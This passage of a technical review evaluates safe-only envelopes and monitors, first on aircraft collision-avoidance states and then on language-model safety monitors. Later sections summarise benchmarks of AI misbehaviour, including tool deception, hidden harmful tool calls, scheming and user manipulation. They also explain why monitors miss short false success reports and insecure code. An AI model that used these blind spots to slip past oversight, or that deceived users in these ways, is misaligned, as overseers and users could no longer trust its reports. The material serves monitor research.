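| One-class support vector machine | 0.995 | 0.817 | 0.997 | 0.337 | 0.868 |
| Convex hull | 0.988 | 0.901 | 0.482 | 0.332 | 0.632 |
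| Uninformative score | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

In two dimensions, the kernel affinity, the two density methods and the neighbour distance all score at least 0.97, so the choice among them matters little. The one-class machine is much less consistent, scoring 0.997 on the discs but 0.337 on the band, probably because of its kernel width. Christensen and colleagues chose its settings by the average margin on the training examples, which doesn't measure whether the boundary includes empty space.

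The hull does badly on the discs because it includes the strip between them, which doubles the accepted area. The *overlap* is the area that the envelope and the true region share, divided by the total area they cover together. On the discs, the hull's overlap is 0.488, against 0.855 for the kernel method with an affinity threshold of 0.5. On the band, the figures are 0.338 and 0.775. The hull's false-inclusion rate on the discs is only 3.7 per cent, but about half of what it accepts is wrong, because the test box is so much larger than the discs that 3.7 per cent of the outside points is about as many points as the discs contain.

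Overlap can also mislead. On the ring, the hull has slightly higher overlap than the kernel method, 0.898 against 0.892, because the hole is small. But the points the hull wrongly accepts are on average 0.358 from the true boundary, compared with 0.144 for the kernel method. The hull accepts the middle of the hole, while the kernel method's errors form a thin layer around the edges.

The five-dimensional shape is convex, so the hull cannot include anything outside it. The hull's low score of 0.632 must therefore come from false exclusions. In five dimensions, the hull of 1,000 points leaves out much of the region.

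These tests favour all the methods that reject sparse areas, because those methods rest on an implicit assumption that failures are spread uniformly, and the researchers spread the outside points uniformly. Most of those points are also easy to reject. Three quarters of the two-dimensional test points lie outside the original square, and in five dimensions 97 per cent lie outside the original cube. A network that switches advisories slightly too late would fail on inputs very close to those it handles correctly, and every method in the table is weakest there.

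### Good rankings with bad thresholds

The kernel method ranked points fairly well in five dimensions, with a score of 0.856. But at an affinity threshold of 0.5, it accepted 86.4 per cent of the points outside the region. Since at most one test point in 32 was inside the region, fewer than one in 25 of the accepted points was inside it.

This happens because weak contributions build up, as described earlier. Seven examples that each contribute an affinity of 0.1 give a total of 1 − 0.9⁷, or 0.52, which passes the threshold.

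Increasing the number of examples from 100 to 10,000 did not improve the overlap, which stayed between 0.022 and 0.029. With 1,000 examples, reducing the maximum kernel width from the default rule's 2.63 median neighbour gaps to one gap raised the overlap to as much as 0.591. The area under the precision-recall curve ranged only from 0.825 to 0.909 across all the widths tested, so that score alone would barely reveal the roughly twentyfold increase in overlap.

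Calibrating the threshold on held-out safe examples largely solves the problem in this test. Christensen and colleagues repeated the calibration 20 times on each of three shapes, including the five-dimensional one. Average false-exclusion rates were 0.6 to 1.1 per cent for a limit of 1 per cent, 4.9 to 5.2 per cent for a limit of 5 per cent, and 9.9 to 10.4 per cent for a limit of 10 per cent. The calibrated envelopes rejected 93.6 to 99.8 per cent of points outside the true region. The calibration does not guarantee this rejection rate, and engineers who don't know the true region could not check it.

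A team without a known region might evaluate its envelope against the convex hull of its own data instead. Christensen and colleagues tried this on the square with a missing corner, where the hull ought to work well because the shape is convex. With 25 examples, the precision curve measured against the hull was a worse estimate of the true curve than a flat line at the true average. The hull became a usable substitute only beyond about 100 examples. On the discs or the band, it would have included the gaps in the safe region.

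### What the convergence theorem promises

Christensen and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed threshold between 0 and 1, the volume on which their envelope and the true region disagree shrinks to zero with probability one as examples accumulate. They assume that the region is bounded, has at least two dimensions and has a reasonably regular boundary, without infinitely sharp spikes. They also assume that the examples are independent and spread evenly over the region, and that the kernel widths follow the default rule.

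The proof depends on how fast the kernels narrow. Under the default rule, the maximum width shrinks to zero, so the envelope eventually rejects any given point outside the region. But the width shrinks more slowly than the median neighbour gap m, so the kernels continue to cover the interior. For N examples and a threshold ζ, every accepted point lies within a distance

ρ = m √(ln N) √(2 ln(N/ζ))

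of the region. If the kernels had a fixed width, this limit would grow with N. In a two-dimensional test with fixed widths, the farthest accepted point moved from 1.03 to 3.43 units outside the region as the researchers added examples. With the default rule, the distance fell to 0.10.

The limit can be very loose for realistic amounts of data. With 1,000 examples and a threshold of 0.5, it is about ten median gaps. That is more than the full width of the five-dimensional shape, so accepting 86 per cent of outside points is consistent with the theorem. By a rough calculation, reducing the limit to a tenth of the shape's width would take about a trillion examples.

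Flight logs are less likely to meet the assumption of even sampling than any other. In Stefani and colleagues' log, for example, about 97 per cent of the cells were empty. The assumption also explains why the theorem doesn't contradict the result that half-planes can't be learned from positive examples. That result requires deployment to concentrate on a state that the safe log gives no grounds to reject. The theorem measures error by volume, so a single state adds no error, however often aircraft visit it.

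The theorem's "true region" is the region that the examples come from. If a log contains unsafe states labeled "safe", the envelope converges to a region that includes them. If aircraft use only part of the safe region, the envelope converges to that part.

Dependence between variables slows the convergence. The kernels can stretch along each coordinate but cannot tilt, so they fit a sloping band poorly. With 1,000 examples, the overlap was 0.916 for a horizontal band and 0.744 for a steep one, although the steep band was also thinner and so harder to fit. Real operating regions often have this kind of dependence, for example when the safe range of speeds changes with altitude.

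### Precision and recall on collision-avoidance states

The aviation tests used the vertical and horizontal collision-avoidance logs described earlier. In the vertical system, the known region allows altitude differences of up to 3,000 feet in either direction, own vertical rates of up to 3,000 feet per minute in either direction, times of up to 40 seconds before closest approach, and any of the nine previous advisories. The horizontal region has seven variables. Both regions are boxes, so the allowed values of one variable don't depend on the values of the others.

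Christensen and colleagues tested each envelope on a million states. They drew half of them evenly from ranges 10 per cent wider than the box and made the other half by slightly changing logged states at random. Precision stayed above 0.99 at every threshold, compared with 0.789 and 0.738 for accepting everything. Recall was much lower:

| System | Recall at the loosest threshold | Recall at the calibrated threshold |
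|---|---|---|
| Vertical | 0.633 | 0.592 |
| Horizontal | 0.655 | 0.461 |

The calibrated threshold was supposed to reject at most 10 per cent of safe states, but it rejected 41 per cent of the in-region test states for the vertical system and 54 per cent for the horizontal one. This doesn't violate the guarantee, which applies to new states distributed like the log. The test states covered the whole box, including large parts with no logged states. The test wasn't designed to measure the effect of benign shift, but it shows what could happen if traffic moved into those parts.

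Envelopes built from random subsets of 5,000 vertical states had almost the same precision and recall at the loosest threshold as the envelope built from all 622,110. The missing recall comes from parts of the true region that the recorded aircraft never entered, so a larger log of the same kind would not recover it.

The high precision is also weak evidence for the kernel method, because the true region is a box. The smallest box around the logged states could not have included anything outside that region, and would probably have accepted more of the inside. The kernel method is designed for regions with holes and curved edges, which this one lacks. Precision here also does not measure whether the network is right, because any state within the ranges counts as correct even if the advisory is wrong.

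The choice of method also matters much more on real data than it did on the two-dimensional shapes. Christensen and colleagues fitted seven other regions to the same states and compared each with their own envelope at its loosest threshold. In the vertical system, the overlap ranged from 0.25 with a region from kernel density estimation to 0.79 with one based on dense clusters. In the horizontal system, it ranged from 0.17 to 0.76. Two engineers with the same log could therefore end up with very different operating regions, although these figures measure agreement between methods, not accuracy.

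Some of the differences may come from how a method encodes the variables. The horizontal envelope treats angles as ordinary numbers, so bearings of 179 and −179 degrees count as 358 degrees apart when they are two degrees apart. It also treats differences between the numerical codes of the previous advisories as distances.

### Removing a danger zone from the log

The box tests check whether an envelope stays within the outer limits of its data. Another test checks whether it can leave out a dangerous area that safe states partly surround. Christensen and colleagues defined the dangerous area as the vertical states with at most 300 feet of separation and at most 8 seconds to closest approach. It contained 62,192 of the 622,110 records, and they built the envelope from 20,000 of the records outside it.

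They then tested how often the envelope accepted held-out points from the zone, with and without the zone's own records as negative examples:

| Method | False-inclusion rate in the zone |
|---|---|
| Kernel envelope, safe examples only | 4.2% |
| Kernel envelope, with negatives from the zone | 0.55% |
| Convex hull | 54.7% |

The hull fails because it accepts much of the space between the logged states above and below the zone. The kernel envelope does far better, though it was fitted without any unsafe states. This is good evidence that an envelope can exclude a large hole in its data.

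But the 4.2 per cent figure depends on the size of the hole. If the test points were spread evenly through the zone and the envelope accepted an even layer along the zone's edges, in the method's scaled coordinates, a layer about 10 feet and 0.07 seconds thick would account for the 4.2 per cent. An unsafe strip 20 feet thick with safe states on both sides would then lie entirely inside the envelope. A network that switches advisories slightly too late could produce such a strip.

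The improvement from 4.2 to 0.55 per cent is a weaker result than it seems, because the negatives came from the same zone as the test points and outnumbered the safe examples by more than three to one. The adjustment procedure finds the negative with the highest affinity, narrows the kernel that contributes most to it, and repeats until no negative has an affinity above 0.01. The procedure took 4,389 steps and changed 235 of the 20,000 kernels. The rest stayed the same, so the envelope would be no better at excluding a second, unforeseen danger zone elsewhere.

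In 72 tests on two of the synthetic shapes, the procedure for adding negatives always brought every known negative below the threshold. At most 5 per cent of the held-out inside points that the envelope had previously accepted also fell below it.

The zone is dangerous for the aircraft, but nobody established that the network's advice is wrong there, and it is where pilots need that advice most. The test therefore shows that the method can reproduce a gap that someone made in the log. If a network failed in the zone and the log recorded those failures as successes, the log would have no gap there for the method to reproduce.

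Christensen and colleagues say their region shows where data are dense, not what is safe. They regard it as one piece of evidence in a larger safety case, and safety inside the region must still be established separately. They did not test wrong labels or a shift between development and operation.

### What unsafe labels buy

A boundary is much easier to place with labelled points on both sides of it. Carlevaro and Mongelli used such labels on a Van der Pol oscillator running backwards in time, a standard system in which states inside a known curve settle to rest and states outside it escape. They gave a support vector data description 300,000 points labelled stable or escaping. It accepted no escaping points and misclassified 1.5 per cent of all points, so the errors must all have been stable points that it rejected. They attribute the good result to the clear separation between the two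 classes.

In *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers*, Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues (2023) turn such labels into a guarantee. They start with any classifier whose boundary can be tightened or loosened by changing one number. They then draw a labelled calibration sample from the conditions of use and tighten the boundary until only a small, fixed number of the unsafe points remain inside. If the sample is large enough, the probability that a new input is both unsafe and accepted is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ.

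The simplest version leaves no unsafe calibration point inside the region. It needs n inputs such that (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ, where ε is the limit and δ is the allowed chance of being wrong. A 1 per cent limit with 95 per cent confidence takes 299 inputs. With a larger sample, the rule can leave some unsafe points inside, which makes the region more useful. With 2,064 inputs, it can leave 51 inside and still guarantee a 5 per cent limit, with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong.

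The theorem limits the share of all inputs that are both unsafe and accepted. If that share is 5 per cent and a region accepts 20 per cent of inputs, then a quarter of the accepted inputs are unsafe. The 2023 paper's wording instead describes the limit as applying to the share of accepted inputs that are unsafe. *Safe and Efficient Social Navigation through Explainable Safety Regions* (Toscano-Duran, Gonzalez-Diaz and colleagues, 2025), which applies the method to simulated robots crossing each other's paths, also writes it as the probability that an input is unsafe given that it is accepted.

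The paper's own test shows the difference, using 20,000 simulated cases of a close line of vehicles whose leader brakes. For a 10 per cent limit, the calibration set had 1,032 cases, and the rule leaves 51 collisions inside the region. In one setting, the region also contained 357 collision-free calibration cases, so collisions made up 12.5 per cent of the cases it accepted. For that setting, the paper reports a collision figure of 16 per cent on test data. This is probably the share of accepted inputs, because the theorem makes such a high share of all inputs extremely unlikely.

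As with safe-only calibration, the guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, but the region may then be of little use. At a 1 per cent limit, the number of collision-free calibration cases inside the region ranged from 825 to 5,378, depending on the classifier and its settings.

The guarantee means little when failures are rare. If the calibration sample contains fewer unsafe inputs than the rule would leave inside the region, the method accepts everything. For the hypothetical collision-avoidance network that fails in one state out of 100,000, accepting every state already meets a 1 per cent limit. To guarantee a limit of one in a million with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need about three million labelled states, even if no unsafe ones were left inside the region.

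*Conformal Predictions for Probabilistically Robust Scalable Machine Learning Classification* (Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, 2024) uses conformal prediction to reach a similar limit. The method gives each input the set of labels that seem plausible for it and accepts the input only if "safe" is the only label in the set. Any unsafe input inside the region therefore has a set that omits its true label, and at most a share ε of all inputs have such a set. The guarantee requires only exchangeable data, but it holds on average over calibration sets, not with high confidence for a particular one.

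When failures are rare, it can be more useful to limit the share of unsafe inputs that the system misses. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) does this with a nearest-neighbour region around unsafe states. A person watches a robot, often in simulation, and stops it when it starts to behave unsafely. The method collects the states where this happened and raises an alarm whenever the robot comes within a calibrated distance of one of them. It uses the same states to calibrate the distance, so none have to be set aside.

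With 25 unsafe states, the miss rate can be limited to 1 in 26, or about 4 per cent, for any measure of distance. A poor measure causes more false alarms, not more misses. The difficulty is finding the 25 unsafe states, which would take about 2.5 million randomly chosen states for the hypothetical network.

The table compares the smallest calibration sets that allow a 5 per cent limit without accepting, or flagging, everything.

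| Method | Calibration data | What it limits | Smallest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated safe-only envelope | Safe examples | Share of safe inputs rejected | 19 safe examples |
| Probabilistic safety region, 95% confidence | Labelled inputs of both kinds | Share of all inputs that are unsafe and accepted | 59 inputs |
| Conformal safety region | Labelled inputs of both kinds | The same share, on average | 19 inputs |
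| Alarm region around unsafe states | Unsafe examples | Share of unsafe inputs missed | 19 unsafe examples |

None of these methods directly limits the share of accepted inputs that are unsafe, which an operator might care about most. A probabilistic safety region limits the share of all inputs that are both unsafe and accepted, and engineers can divide that limit by the share of inputs the region accepts to get the one the operator needs. For example, if the region's limit is 1 per cent and it accepts 80 per cent of inputs, at most 1.25 per cent of accepted inputs are unsafe. Engineers can measure the share accepted without labels.

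Distribution shift remains a problem even with labels. The 2023 paper stresses that its guarantee applies only to the distribution of the calibration sample, so it can fail if unsafe inputs become more common. The miss rate of Feldman and colleagues would still hold after that change, provided the failures were of the same kinds and in the same proportions as before. It would not cover a new kind of failure, which using the alarm can itself cause. In quadcopter flights, Feldman and colleagues made a controller safer by switching to a backup mode when its planned path entered the flagged region. The remaining errors then come from a modified controller, and the original unsafe states may no longer represent them.

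## Experiments with language-model monitors fitted to safe text

Nobody can draw the true boundary of safe text the way researchers drew a box around aircraft states, so researchers test a language model's envelope by collecting examples of harmful text and counting how many it accepts. The envelope usually works as a *monitor*, a separate program that reads users' messages to a model or the model's replies and flags or blocks some of them.

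In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) fitted such an envelope to about 40,000 harmless prompts. They argue that harmful prompts must depart from the patterns of ordinary language, so a detector fitted only to typical, harmless prompts can catch them.

These positive examples are weaker than those in the collision-avoidance logs because nobody checked how a particular model answered the prompts. A model may answer a harmless prompt badly or safely refuse a harmful one. At best, then, the envelope can separate harmless prompts from harmful ones, which is different from separating a model's good behaviour from its bad behaviour.

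### Four features based on neighbours

Three neural networks, called encoders, each turn a prompt into a vector. Ganguly and colleagues then compare m safe reference prompts with n test prompts. Around every prompt they draw a ball that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour in its own set, so safe prompts get balls based on other safe prompts and test prompts get balls based on other test prompts. Four features follow for each test prompt:

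- *Precision* is 1 if the test prompt lies in the ball of at least one safe prompt, and 0 otherwise.
- *Density* is the number of safe prompts whose balls contain the test prompt, divided by km.
- *Recall* is the share of safe prompts that lie in the test prompt's own ball.
- *Coverage* is 1 if at least one safe prompt lies in that ball, and 0 otherwise.

Precision and recall here describe a single prompt and are unrelated to the error measures of the same names. Precision alone gives a union of balls, which are wider where safe prompts are sparse.

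Ganguly and colleagues use three encoders to compute twelve numbers in total for each prompt. They fit either a Gaussian mixture or a one-class support vector machine to the numbers from safe prompts, and reject a new prompt if its numbers are unusual. They split the safe prompts into two halves and compare one with the other so that no prompt counts as its own neighbour.

Recall and coverage depend on the other prompts in the test batch, so they measure more than a prompt's distance from safe text. Ganguly and colleagues prove that recall averages k/n for a batch of n test prompts that follow the same distribution as the safe ones. With k = 5, a ball contains on average 0.5 per cent of the safe prompts in a batch of 1,000, and 0.05 per cent in a batch of 10,000. A prompt's score can therefore change with what other users are sending, and a prompt that arrives alone has no ball. A batch of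 near-identical attacks has very small balls, which may contain no safe prompts even if the attacks are fairly close to safe text.

Their theorems also concern whole populations of prompts. If harmful prompts cover the same region as safe ones but with a different density, their average coverage is lower in the limit of large samples. Suppose m = n, k = 5 and half of the harmful prompts fall where safe prompts are a fifth as dense as harmful ones, while the other half fall where safe prompts are 1.8 times as dense. Average coverage is then 81.6 per cent for harmful prompts and 99.3 per cent for safe ones. With enough prompts, this gap is evidence that the two populations differ. But even where safe prompts are sparser, 63 per cent of harmful prompts have a safe prompt in their ball, so coverage is an unreliable way to identify any single harmful prompt.

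### Strong results on offensive posts, weak ones on harmful requests

Ganguly and colleagues report the "false positive rate at 95 per cent true positive rate", a name that papers use for two different quantities. They define it as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95 per cent of harmful ones, but their numbers fit the other definition, in which the rate is a share of the harmful prompts. In one test, with 250 safe prompts and 46 harmful ones, the reported rate of 4.35 per cent matches 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250. In another, with 1,500 safe prompts and 600 toxic ones, the rate of 22.17 per cent matches 133 out of 600 but no whole number out of 1,500.

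The rates are therefore almost certainly false-inclusion rates, the share of harmful prompts accepted when the envelope accepts 95 per cent of safe ones. If so, the headline figure of 2.0 per cent on OffensEval, a collection of offensive social media posts, means that the envelope accepted that share of the offensive posts. The table gives the results for the version with a one-class support vector machine.

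| Benchmark | Area under the ROC curve | Harmful prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive posts) | 0.994 | 2.0% |
| Davidson (hateful and offensive posts) | 0.991 | 3.5% |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 0.968 | 17.2% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| JailbreakBench (harmful requests) | 0.862 | 45.4% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.810 | 58.5% |
| MaliciousInstruct (harmful requests) | 0.759 | 68.0% |
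| BeaverTails (harmful requests) | 0.608 | 87.6% |
| XSTest (requests that sound dangerous) | 0.580 | 87.6% |

The envelope did very well on hateful posts, but it accepted most of the harmful requests in four of the last five benchmarks. The Gaussian mixture did slightly better on XSTest but still accepted 81.4 per cent. XSTest includes harmless questions that only sound dangerous, and the paper does not state which XSTest prompts counted as harmful. If they included harmless questions, accepting those was correct.

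The comparison with other monitors is less one-sided than the paper's summary suggests. The 37-fold improvement on OffensEval is relative to DuoGuard, a classifier trained on harmful examples, which accepted 75.2 per cent of the posts. Perspective API, a commercial moderation service, accepted 51.7 per cent, and it beat the envelope on Civil Comments, where it accepted 14.1 per cent. Llama Guard 3 accepted 100 per cent of the OffensEval posts, largely because the test reduced its verdicts to a few fixed scores. When the test used the model's underlying probabilities, the rate fell to 70.0 per cent.

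### Is harmful text atypical?

Simpler detectors make it easier to judge the claim that harmful text is atypical. Ganguly and colleagues tested nearest-neighbour distance and Mahalanobis distance, each on its own, using vectors from a text encoder. Nearest-neighbour distance had an area under the ROC curve of 0.803 on OffensEval, 0.425 on AdvBench and 0.221 on BeaverTails. For Mahalanobis distance, the areas were 0.726, 0.272 and 0.252.

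An area below 0.5 means that, by plain distance, a harmful prompt in these benchmarks usually scored as more familiar than a safe one. This is plausible if the harmful prompts are short and plainly worded while the safe collection includes many long or odd ones. It is also a real example of failures concentrated among common inputs, where rejecting unfamiliar inputs does worse than rejecting at random.

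The full method captures information that plain distance misses, but much of its advantage comes from the two features that depend on the test batch. In a separate comparison on four benchmarks, the version with all four features accepted less than 2 per cent of harmful prompts, while the version with only precision and density accepted between 21 and 35 per cent. Those two are the only features that an operator could compute for a single prompt from safe examples alone.

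The choice of encoder also matters. The share of OffensEval posts that the method accepted rose from 2.0 per cent to 41.1 per cent with a four-billion-parameter encoder and to 39.8 per cent with an eight-billion-parameter one. A team with no harmful examples could not discover that the larger encoders were so much worse.

### Recognising the source instead of the harm

In most of these tests, the safe prompts are held-out instructions and questions from general collections such as Alpaca and Dolly, while the harmful ones come from the benchmark. Even an inoffensive social media post differs from an instruction to an assistant in length, spelling, punctuation and purpose. A detector that accepted 95 per cent of instructions and 2 per cent of all social media posts would therefore get the reported score on OffensEval without responding to offensiveness.

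*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) warns of this problem for classifiers of malicious prompts. It lists AdvBench and HarmBench among the data sets in which every item is malicious, and notes that data sets with a single class "enable trivial shortcut learning". A classifier trained on them can learn to recognise the data set. The envelope of Ganguly and colleagues never trains on harmful prompts, so it cannot learn this shortcut, but it can still score well on the test by rejecting anything from an unfamiliar source. To tell whether it is detecting harm or unfamiliar sources, researchers would need harmless posts from the same collection. If the envelope also rejected nearly all of those, it would be detecting that a text is a post rather than that it is harmful.

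The results fit the source explanation quite well. The envelope performs best on social media posts, which look least like instructions, and worst on several benchmarks of harmful requests, which are written much like the safe prompts.

Ganguly and colleagues' test on WildGuardMix was less informative than it could have been. The dataset contains both harmful and harmless prompts, but they again took the safe half of the test data from their own collection. They also counted a prompt as harmful if it was labelled either "harmful" or "adversarial", so rejecting a harmless prompt written in the style of an attack counted as a success. Even so, the envelope accepted 36.6 per cent of the prompts counted as harmful in the human-labelled part.

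Two of Ganguly and colleagues' tests take safe and harmful text from the same source, with very different results. One uses pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a data set in which people chose the better of two responses. With the chosen replies as safe examples and the rejected ones as harmful, every method scored close to 0.5, no better than chance. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to the safe examples, many of which contain profanity, and note that a pair may differ by a single word. The test is therefore very hard, and the low scores don't prove that the other results depend only on differences in source. An appendix also lists HH-RLHF as one of four equal sources of the 40,000 safe prompts, although the main text names only the other three. Given their description of HH-RLHF, the "safe" collection may include toxic text.

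The other test uses OR-Bench, a benchmark that includes harmless prompts that models often refuse because they sound dangerous. The envelope did much better on this test, with an area of 0.934, though it accepted 25.2 per cent of the toxic prompts. This is the best evidence in the paper that the method responds to harm, because the safe and toxic prompts come from the same benchmark, though from separate subsets. However, the envelope was fitted to 3,500 harmless OR-Bench prompts, so the result does not show an operator worried about needless refusals how many such prompts an envelope fitted to the general collection would reject.

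Ganguly and colleagues also tested the envelope on 46 harmful requests disguised as innocent questions from students, and it accepted only two. They take this as evidence that it can detect disguised harmful requests. But a single method produced all 46, and the safe examples came from Dolly, so the envelope could have rejected the requests because of their shared wording rather than their harmful content. Harmless student questions written in the same style would have been a useful control.

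In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) follow a prompt through the layers of a language model and record how its nearest harmless neighbours rank at each layer. They fit an outlier detector only to the records for harmless prompts. With Llama 2, the detector caught 95 per cent of attacks while rejecting 5 per cent of ordinary harmless prompts from Dolly and 2 per cent of harmless but alarming prompts from OR-Bench. The OR-Bench prompts serve as a rough control, showing that the detector doesn't reject everything outside Dolly. However, the attacks come from another data set, AdvBench, and the method assumes that some known malicious prompts are available as anchors, so it isn't a pure test of learning from safe examples.

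### Other languages and specialised subjects

Ganguly and colleagues report that a single envelope fitted only to English text works in more than fourteen languages. On RTP-LX, a multilingual collection of toxic prompts, the area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.977 to 0.982 across fourteen languages. They conclude that harmful content leaves the same geometric trace in every language.

The appendix does not support this conclusion. It lists up to 800 harmful prompts for each language, but only one set of safe prompts, 30,000 from OASST2, a multilingual collection of conversations with assistants. Some of these safe prompts may not be in English, but the paper doesn't report results on safe prompts for any particular language. A detector that rejected every Japanese prompt would get an excellent score for Japanese, because there is no matched set of safe Japanese prompts to reveal its false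 rejections. The near-identical scores show that the envelope rejects toxic prompts in all these languages, but not that it accepts safe ones in each.

The same gap affects the results for specialised subjects. The envelope accepted fewer than 1 per cent of harmful prompts about computer code and human resources, but the safe prompts came from the general collection. Nobody measured how often it rejects ordinary questions on these subjects, such as one about a staff contract. When Ganguly and colleagues used mathematics problems as the safe set, nearly every method separated them from text about cooking or philosophy. The cooking text was harmless, so here too the methods were detecting unfamiliar text rather than harmful text.

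### Seven failures held out of training

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark with more control over what the monitor has seen. Each item is a conversation that includes the model's replies, so the labels describe the model's behaviour and not just the user's request.

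Existing monitors have been trained on so many kinds of failure that it is hard to find one missing from their training data. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own monitor on a restricted set of 85,164 conversations. To build the set, they took prompts from HH-RLHF, instructed a language model to reply with various degrees of harmful intent, and used another model to sort the results into safe and unsafe. Their monitor was a *guard model*, a language model with an added classifier that estimates whether a conversation is unsafe.

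The test sets contain seven kinds of failure that they kept out of training:

- jailbreaks, where unusual wording gets a model to comply with a harmful request
- deception about tools, where the model reports success after a function call has failed or invents a function it doesn't have
- hidden tool use, where the model makes harmful function calls without telling the user
- code with security flaws
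- scheming, where the model's written reasoning reveals a hidden harmful plan
- extreme flattery
- attempts to control the user

To check the separation between training and test conversations, Feng and colleagues had a language-model judge search samples of the training conversations for each failure. For most failures, the judge found matches in fewer than 4 per cent of the guard model's sampled training conversations, but it found attempts to control the user in 7.8 per cent. They attribute most of these matches to mistakes by the judge. The judge confirmed the failure in 92.8 to 100 per cent of the sampled test conversations.

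They then combined the guard model with two detectors fitted to safe conversations. One measures *perplexity*, how badly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the words of a new one. The other computes the Mahalanobis distance from the safe conversations, using the guard model's internal activations at the last word or word fragment. The combined score is

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x),

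where S_OOD is the detector's score and λ its weight. They chose the largest λ that did not reduce the share of familiar unsafe conversations caught, so setting the weight required unsafe examples.

The table shows the share of failures caught by monitors built on Gemma 2 9B. In every column, the threshold rejects 1 per cent of safe conversations like those in training.

| Failure | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis distance | With both |
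|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Deception about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of these seven | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |
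| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The published averages are higher because they also include a set of familiar unsafe conversations, and each of these monitors caught about 91 per cent of that set. The averages over the seven sets are the relevant ones for failures that the monitor has never seen, and there adding Mahalanobis distance raised the share caught from 31.3 to 38.1 per cent.

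The improvement is real but varies across the seven sets. Three of them (scheming, flattery and control) use prompts from the same distribution as the training data, so only the replies are new, and an unfamiliar type of prompt cannot explain their gains of 4 to 11 percentage points. Unfamiliar prompts could explain part of the 18-point gain on jailbreaks, because the experiments included no set of harmless prompts with equally odd wording.

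The gain from Mahalanobis distance also depends on how many safe conversations the operator is willing to reject. At a false-exclusion rate of 0.5 per cent, it raised the average, calculated as in the published results, by 1.2 percentage points, from 33.7 to 34.9 per cent. At 2 per cent, the average rose by 12.2 points, from 44.1 to 56.3 per cent.

A small monitor with both detectors can match a much larger one without them. A monitor built on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and combined with both detectors caught an average of 29.9 per cent across the seven failures. A 32-billion-parameter guard model caught 28.5 per cent by itself.

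### Why tool deception and insecure code get through

Both detectors miss nearly all the failures involving tools or code. Perplexity misses them because it is averaged over the whole conversation, and a false report that a function call succeeded may take up only a few words of a long and otherwise normal one. If ordinary words have a surprise score of 2 and ten words out of 500 have a score of 8, the average rises only to 2.12, which is well within the normal variation between conversations. Flattery is easier to catch because unusual words appear throughout the reply.

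For the Mahalanobis distance detector, Feng and colleagues examined where conversations lie in the guard model's activation space. Familiar conversations fell mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe. The detector produced the smallest relative gains on held-out failures near this line and the largest on those far from it. A large relative gain could still be small in absolute terms, as on insecure code, where the 32-billion-parameter monitor went from catching nothing to catching 3.2 per cent.

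Feng and colleagues suggest that training led the guard model to represent some dissimilar conversations alike, so that the detector can score unfamiliar ones as familiar. Their way of combining the scores may add to the problem, because a confident "safe" verdict from the guard model can outweigh a large distance.

More varied unsafe examples helped with some failures. Feng and colleagues trained guard models on six of the seven failures and tested them on the seventh. The 9-billion-parameter model caught 81.6 per cent of scheming and 40.7 per cent of hidden tool use when each was held out, both far more than Mahalanobis distance caught. It caught only 1.9 per cent of insecure code. Some of this improvement came from similarities between the test sets, since the two kinds of tool failure have much in common. Still, labelled examples of related failures gave the monitor information about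 hidden tool use that no measure of distance from safe conversations had provided.

### The unsafe examples inside the "safe-only" detector

Feng and colleagues fitted the Mahalanobis detector to safe conversations only, but it used activations from a guard model that had also been trained on unsafe ones. They also computed the distance using activations from the original Gemma model, before any guard training. With the last word's activations, the average over the seven failures was 32.1 per cent, barely above the guard model's own 31.3 per cent. Other ways of summarising the original model's activations did little better.

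So nearly all of the improvement depended on a representation shaped by unsafe examples. A guard model's activations emphasise differences related to safety, so unusual values there are more likely to matter than unusual values in a general-purpose representation. This is a good reason to use unsafe examples when they exist, but it also means that the result cannot be applied to systems for which there are none.

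Feng and colleagues report no results for Mahalanobis distance or perplexity without the guard model. The only unfamiliarity score they tested alone was a language model's stated certainty that a conversation met a set of rules. Its published average was 10.3 per cent for the 9-billion-parameter model and below 1 per cent for four of the six models tested. For distances used alone on text, the closest substitute is the set of results from Ganguly and colleagues, in which harmful requests often looked more familiar than safe ones.

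### Safe conversations in Swahili

MOOD also tests benign shift. Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili and kept the thresholds that rejected 1 per cent of the familiar safe conversations.

| Monitor | Safe Swahili conversations rejected |
|---|---|
| Guard model | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 98.4% |
| With both | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis distance, after adding 20 safe Swahili examples | 7.6% |

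With Mahalanobis distance, the monitor rejected almost every safe conversation in Swahili and accepted 98.2 per cent of the conversations with insecure code, so its distance score was far more sensitive to a harmless change of language than to dangerous code. The guard model rejected none of the safe Swahili conversations, but this does not show that it understood them, because a classifier that had learned nothing about Swahili and labelled everything in it "safe" would get the same result.

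Ganguly and colleagues did not make this measurement in their cross-language tests. Their detector and encoders are different, so the detector's false-exclusion rate in Swahili could be much lower. But the MOOD result shows how large the error can be when a test has no safe examples in the new language.

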